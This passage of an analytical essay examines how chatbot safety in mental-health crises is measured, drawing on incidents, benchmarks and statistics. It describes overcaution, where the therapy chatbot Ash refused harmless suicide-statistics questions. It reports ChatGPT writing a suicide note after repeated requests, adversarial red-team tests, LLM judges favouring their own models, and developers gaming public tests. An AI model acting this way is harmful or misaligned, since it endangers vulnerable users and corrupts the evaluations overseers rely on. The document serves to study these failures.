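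OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had combined several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that lawyers intended to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgement because early filings often omit relevant circumstances. That is a fair warning, but the company's own summary of a long chat history could just as easily omit them.

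#### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health-policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents decided not to sue, but her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR her daughter's ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that Rottenberg used the chatbot mostly for things like recipes and job applications. She had also used a prompt from Reddit to turn it into a therapist called Harry.

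When Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a long list of suggestions, including seeing a professional and calling 988. It twice refused to write a suicide note, then wrote one when she asked a third time. Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, says it helped edit the note. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, noticed that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg would not tell her human therapist about her suicidal thoughts. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in other people and might still be alive, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

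ChatGPT gave Rottenberg a crisis referral, so that conversation would count as a success under the Ash audit's definition. So would many of Raine's conversations, if OpenAI's account is right. In both cases, the chatbot failed later in the conversations or in what it left out. A company could therefore report almost no misses while people continued to die in much the same circumstances.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

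A New York Times investigation, also published in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Dividing these cases by ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, about 800 million, gives one crisis per 16 million users, but this is not a reliable failure rate for vulnerable people because the reporters counted only the cases they could find and most users were never at risk. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many risky exchanges took place, or how many went badly without anyone telling a reporter.

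The charity said that more than 2,500 people had used the Tessa chatbot and that it had not seen the chatbot give weight-loss advice before. It did not publish a count of how many users had received such advice, so the failure rate is unknown.

Deaths are even harder to interpret. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users die at that rate, about 108,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot has no effect. Some will have talked to it about suicide shortly beforehand, and their families may find upsetting conversations. But if ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 1,000 additional deaths a year, and press reports and lawsuits could not reveal the increase.

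Many cases never become known. Rottenberg's parents learned about the chatbot Harry months after her death, and only because her best friend asked to see her laptop. The Times investigation found that OpenAI had been unaware of the scale of disturbing conversations on its service. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the messages it had to review. Publicity also affects the count. After a well-known lawsuit, more families will think to search a dead relative's conversations, so reported incidents can rise even while the chatbot is getting safer.

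There is not much public data on OpenAI's newer safeguards either. Since May 2026, adult users have been able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert after a small team reviews a worrying conversation. The company told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how long alerts take to reach parents or how often the system fails to send them.

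According to Giacomazzo, Reiley wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Alone, these would only lengthen the list of incidents, but researchers could compare them with conversations of similar users who disclosed suicidal thoughts and survived. If dangerous responses were much more common in the conversations of those who died, that would be better evidence about how often failures lead to death than anything now available. The comparison would need care, because people in the greatest danger may also have the longest and most difficult conversations, in which a chatbot is more likely to fail.

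## What safety tests can show

Real conversations are mostly private, so outsiders usually test chatbots on invented ones. Researchers write the user's messages, or have a language model write them, and then grade the replies. Failure rates in tests from 2025 and 2026 range from zero to 100%, and a single model's rate can vary widely between tests. *Beyond Simulations* reports that GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers in 2,000 attempts at one published set of prompts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The model gave harmful answers 29% of the time on the suicide and self-harm prompts in another set.

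### What each test counts as a failure

VERA-MH is an open-source test from Spring Health, a mental-health company. One language model plays a user with a scripted background, and an LLM judge grades the conversation on five points: whether the chatbot notices possible suicide risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, talks supportively and respects the limits of AI. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the method on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians graded each conversation on all five points, and 23.9% of their 1,350 ratings were "high potential for harm".

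That figure is a share of ratings. The share of conversations with at least one such rating was much higher, 56% or more based on the LLM judge's ratings, because some points went wrong far more often than others.

| What counts as a failure | Conversations, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Giving information about suicide methods | 2 (2%) |
| Not checking whether a user at possible risk is suicidal or unsafe | 45 (50%) |
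| Not guiding the user to human help properly | 50 (56%) |

The same conversations therefore give a failure rate of 2% or 56%, depending on the standard. The 50% in the middle row is close to the share of crisis calls in which human helpers did not ask about suicide, according to Mishara and colleagues. However, some of the simulated users had no suicide risk.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the test, in which 100 simulated users each hold two conversations of up to 30 turns. Each chatbot receives a grid of 20 percentages and no overall score. This is awkward for a regulator who wants a single threshold, but it prevents a warm tone from making up for dangerous advice.

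*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and edited a checklist of about ten weighted criteria for each conversation. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best met 88.4%. If failure means missing any criterion, the median model failed in 97.7% of conversations, but on the criteria about avoiding harmful content it failed only 5.5% of the time.

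DistressBench's best-known result is that in 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step that the clinician wanted for getting the user help. When the researchers examined 200 of these conversations, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, and only 5.5% offered no route to human help at all. These figures don't fit well with the summary in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". Multiplying 35.3% by 5.5% suggests that models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they fully recognised. That would still be a serious failure, but a far rarer one than the 35.3% figure alone suggests.

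Long checklists also favour long replies. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line and planning next steps takes space. However, VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for giving help in an overwhelming form, so a reply that does well on one test could lose marks on the other.

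Moen (2026), in *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis*, cites two further tests. In one, none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full crisis-response standard. That is a failure rate of 100% of products, but each product's failure could be anything from a missing phone number to dangerous advice. In the other test, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in four of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts. That is a 71% failure rate, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 92%. This result is not comparable with the Ash audit's, because the audit also accepted a referral in the chatbot's reply.

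Some tests pass an empty reply because they check only for harmful content, whereas DistressBench gives it zero marks. One model in DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide plans.

### Difficulty, length and model version

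The failure rate also depends on how hard the testers try to make the chatbot fail. For SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) told a language model to play a vulnerable user and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure within ten turns. They gave the simulated user one of five conditions, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

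In SIM-VAIL, an LLM judge scored chatbot behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The test has no pass mark, but for one experiment the researchers selected conversations that continued after a reply scored at least 7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had two such conversations out of 90. The other eight chatbots together had 518 out of 720 (72%) according to one part of the paper and 482 (67%) according to another. These figures measure how often a determined adversary succeeded. Most real users are not trying to make a chatbot fail, though a person in a manic episode may push just as hard for approval of a reckless plan.

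Chatbots have difficulty with subtle cases even when no one is trying to trick them. The start-up Mpathic tested models on 300 clinician-designed role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. They did worse on eating disorders, where the warning signs can look like ordinary dieting or fitness goals. According to GeekWire, Mpathic also found that leading models generally avoided harmful replies but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. A tester can therefore raise or lower the failure rate by changing the proportion of subtle cases.

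Longer conversations tend to go worse. In SIM-VAIL, the level of concern rose from turn to turn. In DistressBench, models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single exchanges and 68.5% in longer conversations, nearly all of which had only three user messages. Rein and colleagues caution that the longer cases may simply have been harder. They also had people try to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fail in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and found at least one violation in 18. But clinicians who tried to mark which turns in DistressBench's shorter conversations were unsafe agreed little better than chance, so a test can show that a conversation went wrong without showing when a safeguard should have intervened.

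Academic tests often cover models that developers have since replaced, so the failure rates they report may be too high for current products. Transluce found that newer models mostly do better, but Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent.

Most tests also query the model directly, without the consumer app's safeguards. VERA-MH excludes pop-ups and anything staff might do outside the conversation. Leaving out a safeguard like Ash's scanning software could greatly exaggerate a product's failure rate. Transluce got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the apps differ from the models that outsiders normally test.

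Nearly all of these tests focus on crises. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that more than 80 mental-health experts helped build, partly because earlier tests left out everyday conversations about stress or difficult relationships. A low failure rate in emergencies is weak evidence that a chatbot handles those conversations well.

### How low a failure rate a test can prove

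If a chatbot has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *f* by taking logarithms, since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is about −*f* when *f* is small. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

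The number of trials grows quickly as the permitted rate falls, or if the chatbot fails even once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 77,500 |

Most published tests are far too small to show that a chatbot meets the lower limits. A chatbot that handled all 200 VERA-MH conversations perfectly could still fail up to 1.5% of the time. After a perfect result, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% for SIM-VAIL, which has 90 conversations per chatbot, and 0.4% for DistressBench, which has 718. None of these tests could show that a chatbot meets a limit of 0.1%, let alone the 0.01% that a strict ceiling on deaths might require.

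Small tests are much better at showing that a chatbot is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. If a chatbot fails in ten of 20 trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such cases exceeds 30%. A regulator could use a cheap test to reject the worst products and reserve expensive tests for those that pass.

However, a test that requires a perfect score can reject chatbots that meet the regulator's limit. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% failure rate and a chatbot's true rate is 0.05%. It would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A larger test that allowed a few failures would be less likely to reject it, but somebody would have to pay for the extra trials.

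### What the Ash audit can rule out

The audit of Ash found three misses among the 800 conversations that an LLM judge had marked as possibly risky, a rate of 0.38%. With three failures, the numerator in the rule of three rises from 3 to about 7.75, so the upper limit is 7.75/800, or about 1%, more than twice the observed rate.

None of the three misses concerned suicide. Many of the 800 marked conversations contained no risk, and others concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. If all 800 had been about suicide, the rule of three would put the upper limit for missed suicide cases at about 0.4%. At most 536 were really high-risk, which raises the limit to 0.56%, and if only half of those involved suicide, it rises to 1.1%. The test could therefore have found no missed suicide cases even if the true failure rate were about one in 90.

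These limits apply only to conversations that the judge marked. The researchers' random sample of 600 adds little because it would contain only about 16 conversations known to be high-risk, based on Ash's overall rate of about 2.7%.

A larger random sample would solve this problem in principle, but clinicians would have to read about 112,000 conversations to include 3,000 high-risk ones. Letting software select the likely cases is much less work, but the calculation then leaves out any case the software misses.

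### Repeated prompts are not new trials

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and repeated prompts violate this assumption. The researchers obtained GPT-5.2's 2,000 safe answers by submitting 20 prompts 100 times each. If all 2,000 trials were independent, the upper limit on the model's failure rate would be 0.15%. If the model nearly always responds to a given prompt the same way, the test amounts to about 20 trials, and the limit is closer to 14%.

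*Beyond Simulations* shows how much one prompt can affect the result of a safety test. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 the six questions that clinicians had judged most dangerous, 100 times each, and it answered directly 82 times out of 600 (13.7%). All but one of those direct answers were to the same question. Without that question, the rate would have been 0.2%.

A standard correction gives a rough idea of how much repetition costs. If a test repeats each case *m* times, and the results for the same case have a correlation of *ρ*, then

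effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each combination of user and chatbot three times, and the scores from repeated runs had a correlation of 0.75. Their 810 conversations therefore provide about as much information as 324 independent ones. At the same correlation, running 30 prompts 100 times each would provide only as much information as about 40 independent trials, not 3,000. That estimate is probably too low for a single chatbot, because the 0.75 partly reflects differences between chatbots. But it shows why a developer should spend its budget on new cases before adding repetitions.

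Replies within one conversation are not independent. In one SIM-VAIL experiment, the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies remained somewhat less concerning over the next five turns. A company that tests 1,000 replies from 50 conversations therefore has much less evidence than it would have from 1,000 independent replies.

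### LLM judges and clinicians make mistakes

Having clinicians read every conversation in a large test is too expensive, so an LLM judge usually does the grading. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reported that the first VERA-MH judge matched individual clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the issue, and tended to be more lenient. The team later broke the grading into narrow questions, most with a yes-or-no answer. In the validation study, agreement was 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus and 0.77 among the clinicians themselves, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

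Even a good judge misses some failures. Bentley and colleagues tried four LLM judges, which detected 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated potentially very harmful. If a judge detects 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials with no detected failures rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*, so a tester needs 3,750 trials instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

That correction works only if the judge overlooks failures at random. A judge that cannot interpret a user's private code for self-harm will miss the danger every time, however many trials are run. Judges may also favour their own models. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that LLM judges gave milder scores to replies from the exact same model than other judges did. Their main audit used Anthropic models both to play the user and to grade the conversations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with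 an average score of 1.02 out of 10. When OpenAI's GPT-5 filled both roles, Claude's average rose to 1.9. That was still better than any other chatbot's score in the main audit, so any favouritism did not determine which chatbot did best.

Failures reported by mistake are a bigger obstacle to proving very low failure rates. In the validation study, GPT-4o gave the worst grade in about 6% of comparisons where a clinician had given one of the two better grades. If GPT-4o were the judge, a flawless chatbot would appear to fail on about 6% of ratings, and no number of trials could show that its failure rate was below 0.1%. Clinicians would have to check every failure GPT-4o reported.

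Clinicians also disagree with one another. The three who graded each VERA-MH conversation were unanimous on only 75% of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common combination was the best grade from one and the worst from the other. In SIM-VAIL, two clinicians' scores for the same replies had a correlation of 0.41, while the LLM judge's correlation with a clinician was 0.49. Making an LLM judge imitate clinicians more closely will not resolve these disagreements, so someone has to decide, for example, whether a chatbot must ask about suicide when a user says only that life feels pointless.

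### Simulated users may be easier than real ones

A test result applies only to people who resemble the test cases. Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Later versions were better, but clinicians in the validation study still rated the realism of their communication at a median of 3 out of 5. The researchers had also told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' impression of how openly the user did so matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. People who barely hint at their intentions are the hardest to recognise, and a test may include fewer of them than its designers planned.

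Clinicians rated SIM-VAIL's simulated messages more favourably, judging 80% of them broadly plausible or genuine. Belli and colleagues point out, however, that nobody has settled what a realistic conversation with a chatbot looks like. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people often write to chatbots much more bluntly. DistressBench avoids some of this difficulty by having clinicians write the user's messages, but these are fixed in advance, so the user cannot become angrier or withdraw after a cold reply.

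A small group of exchanges that the test leaves out can account for most of the failures. Suppose that 95% of real risky exchanges resemble the test cases, and the chatbot fails in 0.1% of them. The other 5% involve, say, teenage slang that no tester thought of, and the chatbot fails in 20% of those. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the rate the test showed. A million more trials with the same simulated users would not reveal the difference. Developers could reduce this risk by basing test cases on real conversations, as Transluce did, and by adding every new failure they discover to the test.

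### Each update restarts the count

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, that result applies only to the version tested. Once the developer changes the model, the result is still some evidence, but it no longer provides a statistical guarantee. In SIM-VAIL, newer versions generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok was an exception. A regulator therefore cannot assume that an update is at least as safe as the version it replaces.

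Outsiders may not know when a chatbot has been updated. Belli and colleagues warn that a company may change how it processes messages before and after they reach the model, even if the version number stays the same. Rein and colleagues found that content filtering by the service that supplied the models materially changed how two versions of one model compared. The models that simulate the user or grade the replies can also change without notice, which makes it harder to tell whether a lower failure rate reflects a safer chatbot or a more lenient test.

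Rerunning an automated test is cheap. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one chatbot with VERA-MH costs about $220, or roughly $1.10 per conversation, so 30,000 conversations would cost about $33,000. Human grading costs more. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid clinicians $65 per session, typically for grading 16 replies, or about $4 per reply. At that rate, grading 30,000 single replies once would cost more than $120,000, and reading whole conversations would take clinicians much longer. A large AI company could afford this for every major update, but a start-up might not be able to.

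Evidence from live use is slower to collect. The hypothetical chatbot handles 50,000 risky exchanges a year, so it would take about seven months to produce 30,000, and the developer might replace the model before then. ChatGPT probably produces that many within hours, but clinicians would still have to read them, and users would have to consent.

Developers can also learn the contents of a test that is reused. VERA-MH's simulated users are public, and a company could train its model to handle those particular people well. Scale AI keeps half of the DistressBench conversations secret for this reason. Even when the cases are secret, an unsafe chatbot can pass by luck if its developer tries enough times. A chatbot that fails in 0.1% of trials has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer submits 14 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one will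 pass is better than even, so a regulator would need to see the results of every attempt.

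## What stricter limits cost

People who want no dangerous answers at all and people who would weigh risks against benefits both want chatbots to miss fewer suicidal users. They disagree about how much to give up for that. A developer can reduce misses by making its chatbot raise the alarm more readily, but the chatbot will then raise more false alarms. A regulator can go further and ban the chatbot, but its users then lose whatever help it gave them.

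### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk. That is the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity finds 1,485 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only about 13% of the 11,470 people it flags are at risk.

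If *p* is the share of users at risk, then in general

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Because *p* is so small, the result depends mostly on specificity. The table compares three invented settings for the same million users.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | People at risk found, out of 1,500 | People wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
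|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99.9% | 1,275 | about 1,000 | 56% |
| 99% | 99% | 1,485 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1,498 or 1,499 | 49,925 | 3% |

As a detector approaches perfect sensitivity, finding each additional person produces many more false alarms. Raising sensitivity from 85% to 99% finds 210 more people, with about 43 extra false alarms for each. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% finds 13 or 14 more, with nearly 3,000 extra false alarms for each. A regulator who demands almost no misses is therefore, in effect, also asking for a great many false alarms.

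Checking each alarm a second time can remove most false alarms. If a second detector with the same accuracy rechecked the 11,470 alarms, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 1,470 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. About 94% of alarms would be right, but misses would double from 15 to 30. The scanning software in the therapy chatbot Ash works roughly this way. In practice the gain is smaller, because both detectors may well flag the same dark joke by mistake.

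### What happens after an alarm

When 13% of its alarms are correct, the chatbot wrongly flags nearly seven people for each person it flags correctly. The alarms do more good than harm only if they help that one person more than they hurt the others combined.

A banner with a crisis line's number probably passes this test. Ash can show one without interrupting the conversation, so a user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago sees the number and carries on talking. But the benefit may also be small. Insel writes that there is little evidence that showing people a crisis link is effective, although it has become the standard safe response. *Beyond Simulations*, the audit of Ash, did not measure false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms in clinical care can lead to needless hospitalisation, but consider the danger much smaller with AI. Their view is reasonable for a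 banner, but less so for a system that alerts other people.

#### Telling someone the user knows

Adult ChatGPT users can nominate another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff review every case before an alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. The alert gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not always reflect what the user is going through.

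A false alert could embarrass the user or frighten a parent, but the user accepted that risk by enrolling and can leave the scheme at any time. The human review also depends on a fairly specific detector. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users enrolled, a detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity would send the reviewers about 138,000 cases a week. A small team could not read each one within an hour, so OpenAI must either use a more specific detector or set a higher bar for concern. Setting a higher bar would cause the detector to miss more users in danger.

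Alerts may also change what people write. Judd and colleagues note that people who use language models for mental-health support often mention privacy and the absence of stigma as reasons. Suppose a developer raises its detector's sensitivity from 99% to 99.9%, and the extra alarms lead 1% of 1,500 at-risk users to hide their thoughts. The detector would then find 99.9% of the remaining 1,485, slightly fewer than the 1,485 it found before. Nobody seems to have measured how many users hide their thoughts because of alerts.

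#### Sending the police

Crisis lines have long experience with the most drastic response, sending emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) analysed four years of reports from centres in the 988 network. Emergency services went out on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%. Counsellors classed 66,209 calls as involving imminent risk, and in 24.8% of these they sent help without the caller's agreement. That is 0.8% of all calls, which CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* rounds to 1%.

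Many more people fear an unwanted police visit than receive one. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that the 988 crisis line would send law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. The poll does not show how many avoided calling for that reason. But if some did, fear of a dispatch kept them from getting help even though police were never sent to them.

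988 Lifeline (2024) warns counsellors that an encounter with the police can injure or kill a person in crisis, and that Black, Indigenous, disabled and LGBTQI+ people face particular dangers. An involuntary intervention can also leave the person traumatised, ashamed, in debt for an ambulance, and less willing to seek help again. *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by Trans Lifeline, a hotline for transgender people, focuses on callers' experiences of coercion and recommends changes based on them.

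988 Lifeline still keeps dispatch as a last resort. It argues that suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying, especially if they have called a suicide line, and that extreme distress can stop them from seeing alternatives. Crisis lines have also intervened too little in the past. In 2003 and 2004, helpers sent emergency services in only six of 33 apparent suicide attempts in progress (18%). The network wrote guidelines in response, and a 2012 study of eight centres later found a rate of 77%. However, counsellors in that study reported on their own calls, while outsiders had listened in on the earlier ones.

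People taken to hospital by police may be held there involuntarily, and some evidence suggests that this harms people in borderline cases. Liberty Street Economics (2025), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a study that relied on some doctors hospitalising patients more readily than others, so its results apply only to patients about whom doctors might disagree. According to the researchers' *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*, hospitalisation raised these patients' risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It also raised their risk of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%.

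The writer Freddie deBoer objects in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* that the hospitalised patients may have been sicker. The study's method is designed to avoid this problem, so the objection holds only if sicker patients tended to see the stricter doctors. He also objects that the sample was too small for such rare outcomes, and this seems harder to answer. The near-doubling of deaths may therefore be an overestimate.

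A more sensitive detector mostly adds borderline cases, because a less sensitive one already catches the obvious ones. If the finding is even roughly right, the extra people a stricter rule brings to a doctor's attention would therefore tend to be those for whom hospitalisation looks least helpful. For every million users, a chatbot that called the police at every alarm, without first talking to the person as 988 counsellors do, would also send officers to 9,985 people who weren't at risk.

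### Caution that fails the user

Some cautious chatbots avoid the subject of suicide even when answering would be safe. The audit of Ash included 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by how risky it would be to answer them. The table shows how often each model answered directly.

| Clinicians' rating | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 27% | 89% | 92% |
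| Medium | 18% | 62% | 66% |
| High | 0% | 34% | 56% |
| Very high | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

The very-low-risk questions were requests for information such as national suicide statistics. One low-risk question came from someone who was worried about a suicidal friend and presumably needed an answer. Ash answered the safest questions less often than the medium-risk ones, although the researchers write that it adjusts its directness to the risk more appropriately than the general models do. Their claim is true at the top of the risk scale.

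The table illustrates the tradeoff in strictly limiting dangerous answers. GPT-5.2 directly answered every harmless question and more than half of the high-risk ones, while Ash directly answered no high-risk questions and hardly any harmless ones. A regulator who counted only dangerous answers would have no reason to prefer a chatbot that could tell harmless questions from high-risk ones. The percentages measure only how often the answers were direct, not how often they were helpful. An indirect answer can be a good one. For example, a therapist whose client asks for suicide statistics might reasonably ask why.

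A chatbot can also keep answering but gradually stop inviting the person to say more. In the study by Judd and colleagues, OLMo-2-32b invited the fictional client to say more in only 14% of its replies. When the client's latest disclosure was past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Meanwhile, the model became more likely to name the risk. Nearly all its replies expressed empathy and suggested seeking help, so a test that checked only for those two things would have passed almost all of them.

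This evidence of withdrawal is weaker than it first appears. Each message added one risk factor, so the study cannot separate the effect of disclosing more from that of a longer conversation. The model might also have stopped inviting replies by the seventh message about a harmless topic, such as a kitchen renovation. Judd and colleagues caution that their rates may not apply to other models, but they give good reasons to take the behaviour seriously. People who feel dismissed after disclosing something shameful may not disclose it again, and treatments that address suicide directly have worked better than those that avoid it.

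### Whether reducing one harm increases another

Warmth could also do harm. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the SIM-VAIL test, describes how a supportive reply can worsen an illness. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a surface is contaminated, the chatbot reassures them, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again. Someone afraid of abandonment asks whether the chatbot really cares about them. A warm reply soothes them for the moment but may make them more reliant on the chatbot.

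The paper warns that reducing one kind of harm could worsen another. It bases this on a statistical analysis of how 13 scores, such as those for dependence, stigma and approval of risky plans, varied together across 810 simulated conversations. One pattern separated conversations in which dependence and reassurance were the main problem from those in which the chatbot endorsed violence or expressed stigma. A developer that made its chatbot gentler to avoid the second group of problems might make it more likely to encourage dependence.

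But that pattern accounts for only 8.5% of the variation in the scores. A much stronger one, which accounts for 62.4%, separates conversations that were good in most respects from those that were bad in most respects. Chatbots that do better in one respect therefore seem mostly to do better in others too. The researchers also compared existing chatbots rather than making one warmer to see whether dependence rose, so the trade-off is a plausible risk that has not yet been demonstrated. A regulator could guard against it by measuring dependence alongside dangerous answers.

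### What help users would lose

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by a Dartmouth College team led by Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson, is the best-known evidence that generative chatbots can help. The trial included 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half received the chatbot Therabot and daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and the others went on a waitlist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average symptom reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns.

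After eight weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points in the waitlist group, so people without the chatbot improved more than half as much as those with it. The 3.7-point difference is still large for a trial of this kind, but some of it may not be due to the chatbot's therapy, which is why FDA's advisers doubted waitlist comparisons.

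Therabot was also supervised by staff, who stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate responses, about one for every eight people with access. The trial therefore measured the benefit of a chatbot with human supervisors, and a company that released the same model without them could not assume the same result. Heinz told Dartmouth that such a chatbot's ability to respond to anything makes it both effective and risky.

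Simpler chatbots have also helped people. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term improvements in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial of such a chatbot, depression improved more among students who used Woebot, which then relied on scripted replies, than among students who received only information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations, roughly half of Therabot's advantage over a waitlist. The trials differ too much for a precise comparison, but they suggest that if a limit ruled out generative chatbots, people willing to use a scripted one would still get some of Therabot's benefit.

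Woebot's developer compared the two types directly in a two-week double-blind trial, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. In the trial, 81 people used a version of Woebot with generative features and 79 used a rules-based version. This design isolates what generative AI adds, but the trial was far too small to measure rare harms. Even if none of the 81 had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as 3.6% of users. The trial also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a suicidal plan or intent. Evidence of benefit from such trials comes mostly from people at low risk, and it is unclear how far it applies to those at highest risk.

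#### What users report

Some users at high risk credit a chatbot with saving their lives. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika and reported in 2024 that 30 of them (3%) had volunteered that it stopped them from attempting suicide. But the survey could not include anyone who had died after talking to Replika, and the students chose whether to take part. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. The 3% may also be too low, because the researchers didn't ask every student whether Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

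Other research points to possible harm from heavy use. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week experiment with 981 people who used ChatGPT. Those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether participants used text or voice, but not how long people used it. Loneliness may have led people to the chatbot, or the chatbot may have kept them from their friends, so the study doesn't show whether a limit on use would help or harm them.

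### What people would do without the chatbot

How much help users would lose under a ban depends on what they would do instead. They might see a professional, tell a friend, open another chatbot or do nothing.

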